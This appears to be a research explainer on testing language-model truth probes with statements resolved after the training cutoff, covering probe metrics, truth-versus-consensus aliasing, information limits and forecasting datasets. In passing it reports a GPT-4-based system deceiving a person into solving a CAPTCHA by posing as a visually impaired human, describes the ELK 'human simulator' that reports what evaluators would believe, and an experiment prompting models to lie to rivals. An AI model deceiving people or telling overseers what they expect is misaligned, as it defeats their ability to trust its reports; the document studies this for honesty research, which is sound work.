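# Testing truth probes on statements that resolve after a model's training cutoff

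## Truth probes, training cutoffs and the problem of human consensus

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as the model processes a statement and returns a score for whether the statement is true. Researchers want truth probes because a model's written output can be false even when the model appears to hold the right answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case, documented by OpenAI, in which a system based on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by posing as a human with poor eyesight. The system had just written in its working notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

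A language model's training data ends at a certain date, called its training cutoff. Researchers train and test truth probes mostly on statements about matters settled well before that date, on which nearly everyone agrees. A probe could therefore score well by tracking either truth or consensus, meaning what the people who wrote the training data generally assert. Statements resolved only after the cutoff can help distinguish the two, because the training data didn't contain their answers.

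### Activations and linear probes

A model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Like most researchers in the field, they used the activation at the final token, here the full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then.

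A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the logistic function:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The logistic function turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to give high values to statements labelled true and low values to statements labelled false, without changing the language model.

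Suppose a probe gives four statements the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the statements scored 0.9 and 0.4 are true. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The probe orders three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and here it is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.225. A probe is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 70% of statements scored 0.7 turn out true. With statements sorted into bins by score, the expected calibration error is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of true statements, weighted by bin size. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.2 and the error is 0.25. A probe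 that returned 0.5 every time would have a calibration error of zero on these four statements, but it would be useless because it could not separate true statements from false ones. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but worsen the Brier score to 0.27. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, the logistic function puts a score between 0 and 1 but does not make it a calibrated probability.

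The best-known training set for truth probes comes from Marks and Tegmark. For each city with more than 500,000 inhabitants, they filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" once with the correct country and once with a wrong one. For example, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is labeled true and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is labeled false. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also made sets on Spanish vocabulary and number comparisons, as well as negated versions of the city and vocabulary sets.

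Marks and Tegmark found that, in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95% accuracy. They also subtracted the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations of a false statement. With a direction taken from the city statements and their negations, this moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output 85% of the way from its usual answer on false statements to its usual answer on true ones. The model's output therefore depends on this direction, whatever it encodes.

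Later work narrowed the claim. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the affirmative city statements, those from layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards, a problem that disappeared only in the middle layers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, obtained AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple true/false statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AUROCs fell as they added typos, changed the word order or translated the sentences, even though they trained and tested the probes on the altered text. A probe's good performance on plainly worded facts therefore depends partly on the wording.

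### Why settled facts cannot separate truth from consensus

Marks and Tegmark ruled out the possibility that their probes simply detect likely text. On the negated city statements, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text had a correlation of −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country, even though it makes the statement false. A probe for likely text would therefore fail on these statements. It is harder to rule out that the probes detect consensus, because negating a statement reverses both its truth and whether people believe it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed", and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) expresses a similar reservation about what truthfulness probes measure.

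The obstacle is one of arithmetic. Give each training statement a truth label t and a consensus label c, both 0 or 1. To train a probe on labels y, one minimises the sum over all statements of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If t = c for every statement, this sum is the same for every choice of weights, whichever label is used for y, so training a truth probe and training a consensus probe are the same calculation. In testing, if the two labels differ on a share d of the statements, a probe's accuracy as a truth probe and its accuracy as a consensus probe differ by at most d, since each disputed statement counts as right under one label and wrong under the other. The city list may contain a few disputed items (Russian official sources have denied since 2014 that Sevastopol is in Ukraine), but five in a thousand would make the two accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point. Adding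 more facts of the same sort does not help distinguish a truth probe from a consensus probe.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and built a game in which the labels agree on some trials and differ on others. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, where a probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to one. In a Gemma-2-9B model that answered falsely on every rival trial, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the final layer, so it predicted the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, but it also had about twice as many training examples, which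 may explain part of the gain. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. A probe trained on aliased labels may therefore track either one, and finding out which requires testing it where the labels differ.

### Reporting knowledge and simulating a human

The same ambiguity is central to a well-known problem in AI safety. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Humans train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

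Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own information about the room into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical on the simple cases, so their loss is too. When a thief tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. If the training labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

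*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that perfect training labels are not enough to guarantee an honest model. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make one in some situation outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. For example, a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts could learn to predict either real bugs or the bugs the engineer would notice, even if every verdict is correct. The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it does not apply directly to truth probes, which read activations. Friedl and colleagues hope that tools for reading a model's internals will help. But people also supply the labels for truth probes, and a probe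 that follows consensus instead of truth is like a model that simulates its evaluator.

One way to tell which of two sets of labels a probe follows is to score it only where they disagree. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses prompts that name either Alice, whose labels are correct, or Bob, whose labels are sometimes wrong. On the examples where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows Alice, and an AUROC of 0 means it follows Bob. Applying this method to truth and consensus requires statements on which the two differ, or statements for which the training data contain neither the truth nor a consensus.

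### Four kinds of statement

Sorting statements by what the training data hold gives four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the training data hold | What could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | The answer and general agreement with it | Truth or consensus |
| Misconception | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | A popular error and its correction | Truth or the view of informed writers |
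| Obscure fact | "The city of Hungerford is in the United Kingdom." | The answer, in few places and with little comment | Truth or the word of those few sources |
| Unrecorded outcome | For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023: "A major earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024." | Neither the answer nor an agreed view of it | Something other than a recorded answer |

Misconceptions seem like the natural test of whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion, because a probe that followed popular opinion would fail on them. *TruthEval* (2024) defines misconceptions as false statements that most people still believe even though the answer is established. The standard collection is TruthfulQA, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as 817 questions, mostly about false beliefs that appear frequently in training data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses familiar misconceptions,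 such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in sand.

However, passing this test is only weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. These misconceptions are well known to be false, and much of what people write about ostriches and sand corrects the belief. The training data contains the right answer and informed writers agree on it, so a probe could pass by tracking what those writers believe. Marks and Tegmark list "statements which educated people believe" among the notions they do not separate from truth, and testing on misconceptions does not separate the two either.

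Beliefs that were once respectable raise a related difficulty. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that historical figures would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and others on the same topics that they would have rejected. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to play such a figure, the probe marked down the accepted falsehoods less than the rejected ones, for all 15 figures. Both groups are false, so the score depended partly on what the speaker in the prompt would believe. But on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the accepted falsehoods reached only 0.43 after fine-tuning on the role, and fine-tuning had added just 0.05.

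Obscure facts appear much less often in training data than well-known ones, so they are useful for checking whether a probe merely tracks how often people have said something. But the few sources that mention Hungerford place it correctly, so the claims in the data still match the truth. The model may also never have learned the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model may never have encountered the name Bissau in training. In that case, the label describes what the person who made the dataset knew.

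Outcomes that were unrecorded at the training cutoff have no correct answer on file and no group of people who already agree on one, whereas misconceptions have both. No one, expert or otherwise, could have reported the Noto earthquake in 2023, so a probe that imitates human verdicts has none to imitate, and the label depends only on the event. Statements about invented places, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"), are equally absent from the training data, but no later event will give them a truth value to score against. Because the model lacks the answer to an unrecorded outcome, there is less reason to expect a high score from any probe, even one that tracks truth faithfully wherever the model has the information. What a probe follows instead needs its own analysis.

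### Two distinctions

A post-cutoff statement is about an event that happened after the training cutoff, like the Noto earthquake. A later-resolved statement was already under discussion before the cutoff but was resolved only afterwards. For the same model, an example is "Donald Trump will win the 2024 US presidential election", which was the subject of polls, bets and newspaper columns in 2023 and was settled by voters in November 2024. The two groups overlap, since the election also took place after the cutoff, but the earlier discussion matters because it puts opinions into the training data, and these sometimes lean heavily to one side. When most commentators agreed on the right answer, truth and consensus coincide, as they do for Paris. A statement that most of them got wrong behaves like a misconception whose correction is not in the training data, which makes it a sharper test than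 TruthfulQA can offer.

Truth probes also differ from correctness probes, which predict whether the model's own answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave models questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and recorded the activation at the end of the question, before the model answered. They then labelled each activation by whether the model's answer was right. Probes trained this way on general trivia reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on the city questions across six models, against 0.66 to 0.71 for classifiers given only the wording of the question. A truth probe is instead applied to a finished statement. It should give "The city of Hungerford is in France" a low score even if the model would answer the question correctly.

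Confusing the two becomes a serious problem when a test includes questions about events after the cutoff. Models get most of these questions wrong, so if the test's older questions are easy, whether the model answers correctly nearly coincides with whether the question predates the cutoff. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a correctness probe may then only detect that a question mentions 2025. To separate correctness from date, the paper adds obscure pre-cutoff questions to its benchmark, which the model also tends to get wrong, and tests the probe on pre-cutoff questions alone.

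## What a probe can track when the outcome is not in the training data

A model's activations can't contain more information about an event than its training data and the prompt provide. For an event after the training cutoff, this is often very little, which limits how accurate any truth probe can be, however capable the model is. The probe's score could track several things, including the evidence available before the cutoff and the year mentioned in the sentence.

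### The information limit

Let D stand for all the data that went into the model, x for the prompt (including the statement itself), h for the activation, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the statement turns out true and Y = 0 if it turns out false. Training converts D into the model's weights, with the help of some random numbers that have nothing to do with Y. The weights and the prompt then determine h. For a given prompt, the activation is therefore at best as good a guide to the outcome as the training data:

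I(Y; h | x) ≤ I(Y; D | x)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *Epistemology and Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske explains the measure with eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo naming the person selected. The draw reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one, which generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. All 3 bits reach the employer if the memo always gives the right name, but none do if the messenger loses the memo and writes down one of the eight names at random, even when that name happens to be correct. A probe can also be right about an unforeseeable event by luck, so only its record over many statements is informative.

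The limit on information implies a limit on scores. Let q be the ideal probability that Y = 1 given D and x, meaning the probability that a perfect reasoner with access to both would assign. If a probe returns the score s, its expected squared error is

E[(s − Y)²] = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

A perfect probe returns s = q, which removes the first term. The probe can't change the second term, so no probe can have an expected Brier score below the average of q(1 − q) over the test set. Expected accuracy is highest when the probe calls a statement true if q exceeds 0.5 and false otherwise, which is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger.

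Suppose that half the statements in a test set have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.6. The best possible accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 75%, but calling every statement true also gives 75%. The best possible Brier score is (0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165, compared with 0.1875 for predicting the base rate of 0.75 every time. Ranking the statements by q gives an AUROC of only 0.70, and no other ranking does better on average.

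A probe with 95% accuracy on this set would therefore be a sign of leakage, meaning that information about the outcomes had reached the model, the question or the probe. On 200 such statements with independent outcomes, an ideal probe gets 150 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so it would be very unlikely to get 190 right. In bits, the outcomes have 0.81 bits of uncertainty per statement, of which D and x can remove 0.09, while 95% accuracy requires removing at least 0.52. A small test is less conclusive, since an ideal probe would get 19 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time. A large test is also less conclusive if one event, such as a national election, settles many of the statements.

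Nobody knows q for a real event, although good human forecasts give a rough idea of it. Dretske notes that an information-based theory of knowledge can treat probability either as an objective fact or as somebody's degree of confidence. The inequality holds on both readings, but the value of q may not be fixed, because two careful readers of the same data can disagree about whether it is 0.6 or 0.7. Mathematical conjectures are an exception, since their truth follows from axioms and an ideal reasoner would put q at 0 or 1.

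The limit also depends on counting everything that belongs in D and x. If researchers train the probe on resolved outcomes, those labels belong in D, and a label for one statement about an election may reveal the answer to another. The wording of the prompt can also give away the outcome. Someone who writes test statements in 2025 might include one about the Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024. Hardly anyone writing in 2023 would have picked that place and day, so the wording is itself a reason to think something happened there. An ideal reasoner who knew how people compose test sets would give the statement a high q, although seismic records up to 2023 would make an earthquake there on any particular day very unlikely. A probe could score well on such statements without exceeding the limit, but its success would reflect the test writer's hindsight.

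### What a score could follow

Suppose a probe trained on settled facts reaches an AUROC of 0.62 on unrecorded outcomes. This score is well within the limit for many sets of events, and any of the explanations listed below could account for it. The last column gives a change that should move the score if that explanation is right.

| What the score follows | Expected pattern on unrecorded outcomes | What moves the score |
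|---|---|---|
| Probability on the evidence | Likely events score above unlikely ones, whether or not the probe is calibrated | Different evidence in the training data |
| The outcome people expected | Commentators' favourites score high, including the ones that lose | A shift of opinion without new evidence |
| Plausibility or frequency of the wording | Statements that describe typical events in common phrases score high | A paraphrase in rarer words |
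| Unfamiliarity | True and false statements with new names score alike | Replacing a new name with a well-known one |
| The date cue | True and false statements about late years score alike | Changing the year |
| An upcoming refusal | Scores split by whether the model is about to decline to answer | A prompt that makes the model answer |
| Nothing stable | Probes that agree on settled facts disagree with one another, with AUROCs scattered around 0.5 | Retraining on other settled facts |

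Probability on the evidence and public expectation are hard to tell apart, because commentators read the evidence too. The two differ when public opinion is biased. Suppose nearly all of a country's newspapers expect its football team to win a match, but the team has a 30% chance of winning, based on its past results. A probe that follows the evidence would score the win at about 0.3, and a probe that follows opinion would score it much higher. A single match would not show which probe is right, but about thirty wins in a hundred such matches would show that the probe following the evidence is.

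Probes may be more prone to track plausible wording on these statements than on settled facts. Marks and Tegmark's probes did not simply track how likely the text was on negated statements about cities, but the model had answers to compare those statements with. When the model has no answer, the likelihood of the text may be the only thing a probe can track. The AUROC could even fall below 0.5, because true statements about later events often contain names that were obscure before the cutoff, such as a new minister's, while false versions made by substitution may contain famous ones.

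*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measures how well classifiers detect the date cue and an upcoming refusal. Classifiers given only a question's wording could tell whether it concerned events before or after the cutoff with 94.0% to 95.2% accuracy, mainly from the year. A probe on the model's activations reached 98.2%. The paper treats this as a check that the date cue works, since such a result is hardly evidence of anything internal to the model. The activations helped more in predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. A probe on them beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points on the post-cutoff questions, where all the refusals occurred. These gaps are about four times the variation between test folds. The paper argues that the activations must encode this choice, because the model makes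 it.

The activations helped much less in predicting correctness than in predicting refusal. Adding them improved correctness predictions over the best prompt-based classifier by 2.4 points on all questions and by 3.0 points on pre-cutoff questions, but made them 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. All three differences are within the variation between folds. A truth probe on a chat model may therefore find a strong refusal signal and almost nothing about the outcome, at least in models of this size. However, the experiment used questions, and a statement may not produce that refusal signal unless the prompt asks the model to judge it.

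The remaining possibility is that the score follows nothing stable, which can happen because many different probes fit the training data equally well. Suppose a probe has weights w, and we add to them any list of numbers v for which v · (h − μ) = 0 on every training statement. The new probe gives every training statement the same score as the old one, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. On a new activation, the two scores differ by v · (h − μ), which can be large. With 1,500 training statements and activations of 4,096 numbers, there are at least 2,597 independent directions to choose v from. The usual penalty on large weights selects one of these probes by the size of its weights, regardless of how it treats new kinds of statement. A probe's boundary can fail even on settled facts when the sentences change form, as in the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues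 found on negated city statements.

### How truth directions may arise in training

Which of these explanations is likely depends partly on why a model trained only to predict the next token would have a truth direction at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then predict the text that follows better by lowering its confidence in the usual answers. For example, an author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

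They looked for such clustering in a set of news articles with 71,274 labelled mentions of events. About 2.1% of the mentions were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that talks did not take place also counts as false.

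The main experiments use an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which case applies reduces the loss on the last attribute by up to H(ρ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. This limit is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value used in these experiments.

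A one-layer transformer trained on these examples learned in two phases. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted them confidently even after a false pair. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true pairs from false ones, and the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. Small transformers with two to nine layers learned in the same order when trained on ordinary sentences about facts. When every training example was true, the model had not developed a linear encoding of truth by the end of training.

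The mechanism is a comparison between the stored attribute and the stated one. In a simplified version of the model, with all coefficients set to 1, reading subject x and attribute y adds the following to the activation:

ζ = −e(x) + e(s(y)) + u(g(x)) − u(y)

Here g(x) is the attribute stored for x, and s(y) is the subject for which y is stored. Each e and u is a separate direction of length 1, with e for tokens the model reads and u for tokens it may predict. If the pair is true, then s(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the terms of ζ cancel and its squared length is 0. If the pair is false, no terms cancel and the squared length is 4. The model next rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, which turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

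Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when a sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that Llama's truth direction arose this way. The paper presents its small model as a proof of concept.

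If the account is broadly right, a truth direction of this kind tracks consensus, because the "true" attribute in the artificial world is by definition the one that is frequent in the training data. An unrecorded outcome has no frequent answer to compare a statement with. If the subject is new to the model, and the new tokens have had no effect on its weights, the terms e(x) and u(g(x)) drop out of the equation. The squared length is then 2 for every familiar attribute, halfway between the values for true and false statements, whether or not the statement is correct. If the attribute is also new, all four terms drop out and the length is 0, as for a true statement. Real models don't have such clean gaps in their weights, but the example shows that unfamiliar statements need not score low.

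An out-of-date answer stored in the model hurts a probe's results more than a missing answer does. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023, "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer" contradicts the stored answer, Rishi Sunak, although it became true in July 2024. A probe that tracks whether a statement matches the stored answer should score the newly true statement low and the outdated one high. On a test set of such changes, its AUROC would be close to 0 even with no defect in the probe.

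Polls, past results or published forecasts in the training data may give a large model an expectation about an event, and the same comparison could then measure how well a statement matches that expectation. The score would be graded, and might follow the evidence or public opinion depending on where the expectation came from. The artificial world cannot show whether this happens, because each of its subjects has exactly one stored attribute and no partial evidence about others. The effect of preceding sentences in Llama suggests giving the model each test statement in a separate prompt, since false statements in a list could lower the scores of those after them.

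### Information about an event that has not yet happened

Activations in a model whose training data ended in 2023 can carry information about an event in 2024, even though the event cannot have caused anything in the model. Philosophical theories of information explain how this is possible.

In Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. The dependence must be lawful, not accidental. Tea leaves that happen to match someone's future carry no information about it, because their arrangement does not depend on what the person will do. A barometer reading does depend on the coming weather, because the present state of the atmosphere causes both.

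An election can also share a cause with the training data. Economic conditions in 2023 affected both the journalism that entered the training data and how people voted in 2024, so the model's activations can carry information about the vote. Ay (2020) makes the general point in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* that mutual information between two quantities need not reflect the causal flow between them. A good score on later events is therefore not evidence that information from after the cutoff reached the model, as long as the score stays within the limit.

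Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 is much harder to meet. He accepts that before a fair draw with a million tickets, nobody has the information that a given ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will. One of his reasons is that probability can fall along a chain of signals. If the standard were 0.9, two links that each make their source 0.91 probable would both meet it, but the probability across the whole chain could fall below it. A probe's score comes at the end of such a chain, which runs from the world to written text, then to the activation and the probe. By Dretske's standard, an activation could carry the information that a solar eclipse would occur on 8 April 2024, which astronomers had calculated long before, but not the result of that year's US presidential election.

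Suppes, in *Probability and Information*, objects that this replaces the real world with an ideal one in which only the simplest cases qualify. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, drops the requirement. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. He measures the change as log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old, and distinguishes it from the signal's overall support, which is the new probability. Evidence that raises a candidate's chance of winning a close election from 0.5 to 0.6 carries 0.26 bits in favour of a win. Evidence that lowers an incumbent's chance of re-election from 0.95 to 0.90 carries 0.08 bits against re-election, although it remains very likely.

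The choice between these theories affects the labels. Under Dretske's theory, a fair test of what information the activations carry would include only events whose outcomes were already guaranteed by earlier conditions, which would exclude elections, matches and lotteries. Scarantino's theory allows a label for every outcome, but one in ten statements scored 0.9 should turn out false, so a false statement with that score is not necessarily an error. Testers would also need to record how common each kind of outcome is. Otherwise a probe could get credit for reflecting the fact that incumbents usually win, even if it has picked up nothing about a particular incumbent. Scarantino's theory suits this purpose better because most events in a useful test set are uncertain.

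Dretske's theory is more useful for interpreting a wrong score. A child who has learned the word "bird" and applies it to an aeroplane has misrepresented the aeroplane, because the child's concept developed to carry information about birds. Dretske then asks why a child who learns "water" does not learn "oxygen", given that every sample of water contains oxygen atoms. His answer is to test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. Truth and consensus similarly go together in a truth probe's training, and statements on which they differ serve the same purpose as rust. The analogy breaks down in one respect, because a child with a sample of rust has everything needed to respond to it, whereas an activation may hold no information about an unrecorded outcome. Success on such outcomes would count against the idea that the probe follows only a recorded consensus, but failure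 would leave the question open.

### Whether a forecast is already true

Labeling a forecast also raises the question of whether it was already true when someone wrote it. If the winner of the 2024 election was still open in 2023, "Donald Trump will win" may not have been true then. Aristotle discusses this problem in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*. He writes that there either will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow, but neither outcome is necessary today. The worry is that if the prediction is true today, nobody can prevent the battle.

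The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz responded by adding a third truth value, "undetermined", for statements about an open future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* explains, a disjunction of two undetermined statements is also undetermined in his system, so "There will be a sea battle or there will not" is undetermined, although it seems plainly true. Richmond Thomason's supervaluationist theory avoids this by counting a statement as true if it holds in every possible future, false if it holds in none, and neither otherwise. The disjunction is then true even though neither half has a truth value, which some philosophers find odd.

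Other theories use only two truth values. Arthur Prior, who founded modern tense logic, preferred to count a prediction as true only if the predicted event must happen, so "There will be a sea battle" and "There will be peace" are both false while either could still happen. MacFarlane rejects that view in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*. Another tradition, going back to William of Ockham, holds that one of the possible futures is the actual one, and that a prediction is true if it matches that future and false if it doesn't, even if nobody can know which future it is.

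In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2003) imagines that Jake predicts a sea battle and that Sally tells him the next day, during the battle, that he was right. Jake's prediction seems neither true nor false on the day he makes it, yet Sally's remark seems correct. MacFarlane accepts both judgements by making truth depend on when someone assesses the prediction as well as on when Jake made it. In *MacFarlane on Relative Truth*, Heck considers a simpler reply, that the later remark is acceptable because it conveys that a sea battle occurred, which is true whatever the status of the original prediction.

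For someone building a test set, these theories disagree only about forecasts in their original wording:

- On the Ockhamist view, the outcome gives the right label, and the forecast deserved it from the start.
- On MacFarlane's, the outcome gives the right label only for an assessment made after the event.
- On the three-valued and supervaluationist views, a forecast assessed at the cutoff should have neither label. They differ over "A or not A", which a supervaluationist labels true.
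- On Prior's, a forecast assessed at the cutoff should have the label "false", and so should the forecast of the opposite outcome.

A third label such as "undetermined" describes the world, so it should not also be used for outcomes the model merely doesn't know. If someone tossed a coin the day after the cutoff, it has already landed heads or tails, even if the model cannot say which. "Undetermined" also doesn't mean a score of 0.5, because an open election may have a clear favourite, and a probe that gave every open question 0.5 would discard the evidence for it.

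A past-tense statement with a fixed date avoids the dispute. Under all of these theories, "Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024" is true for anyone who assesses it in 2025. If the test set keeps the forecast's original wording, each label should include the date from which it applies.

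## Choosing and wording the statements

A useful test statement needs a definite truth value and a date from which that value applies. Ideally, there is also a record of what people thought about it before the training cutoff. Such statements can come from news reports, forecasting questions, scheduled measurements and open problems.

| Material | Opinion in the training data | Resolution | Wait |
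|---|---|---|---|
| News events after the cutoff | None for surprises, some for planned events | Only as clear as the report, which may be late | None if the model is older than the news |
| Tournament and market questions | Often a lot, if the question was open before the cutoff | Rules written in advance | Days to years |
| Scheduled measurements, such as unemployment figures or match results | Past values, and favourites in sport | A named body publishes the result | Known in advance |
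| Open scientific and mathematical questions | Sometimes decades of it | Exact in mathematics, gradual in most sciences | Unpredictable |

News is the largest source of statements, and it includes many events that people had no prior opinion about, like the Noto earthquake. Anyone testing a model from 2024 can already draw on two years of later news, but whoever writes the statements will know how the events turned out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, avoided this by having AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people curate the questions.

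Tournament and market questions often come with a crowd forecast, the probability that traders or forecasters gave to an outcome on a stated date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that every platform over-represents US politics and has its own speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. Many questions also resolve slowly. The paper's set of 20,000 resolved questions from the platform Manifold spans five years.

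Statements about scheduled measurements have the most predictable wait for a label. "The US unemployment rate for June 2024 was above 4.0%" can be labeled on a day announced in advance, though the statement should specify the first published figure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises its data. The tester can also choose a threshold near the middle of the plausible range, so that both answers are about equally likely and there is little opinion about the answer that a probe could track instead of the truth.

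Mathematical questions have the clearest resolutions. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, calls mathematics the only discipline in which people can pose a problem and unambiguously solve it a century later. Fermat's Last Theorem took 357 years and the Poincaré conjecture 98. The wait is now often much shorter, because mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In other sciences, an answer rarely becomes official on a single day. Chandak and colleagues add that newspapers report scientific breakthroughs late, so the answer may be public well before the date in the question.

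### Generating questions from news

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, a dataset of questions for training language models to forecast. They began with 248,321 articles that Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times published between June 2023 and April 2025. They took the articles from fixed monthly snapshots of the web because a search engine may return a page that its publisher updated after the date shown.

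The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions per article. Each has a short background, an answer taken word for word from the article, and resolution criteria that give a source of truth, a resolution date and the accepted form of the answer. For example, one question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The source of truth is the Ukrainian parliament's official announcement, and the answer, which must be a full name, is Yulia Svyrydenko.

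Most of the questions did not survive the filtering:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three questions per article | 744,963 |
| A second model checks that the article settles the answer and that only one answer is correct | 295,274 |
| The same model picks the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Removal of questions that still reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Removal of unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
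| Removal of questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions picked in the third step contained the answer in their text, although the prompt had forbidden it. The second model, Llama-4-Maverick, fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and an exact text search removed the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, while training the same model on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better.

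The 52,183 questions are the training split. The validation split has 207 questions based on 500 Guardian articles from July 2025. The test split began as 1,000 questions, which a stronger model wrote from articles in Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, covering May to August 2025. Chandak and colleagues first dropped questions that an AI system with web search could not answer. They then used the same system to find the earliest date on which each answer was public, and kept the 64% that had resolved in May 2025 or later. Finally, they checked the rest by hand and rejected questions that were ambiguous, too local, already settled or about events that an article had only announced as planned, which left 302 questions.

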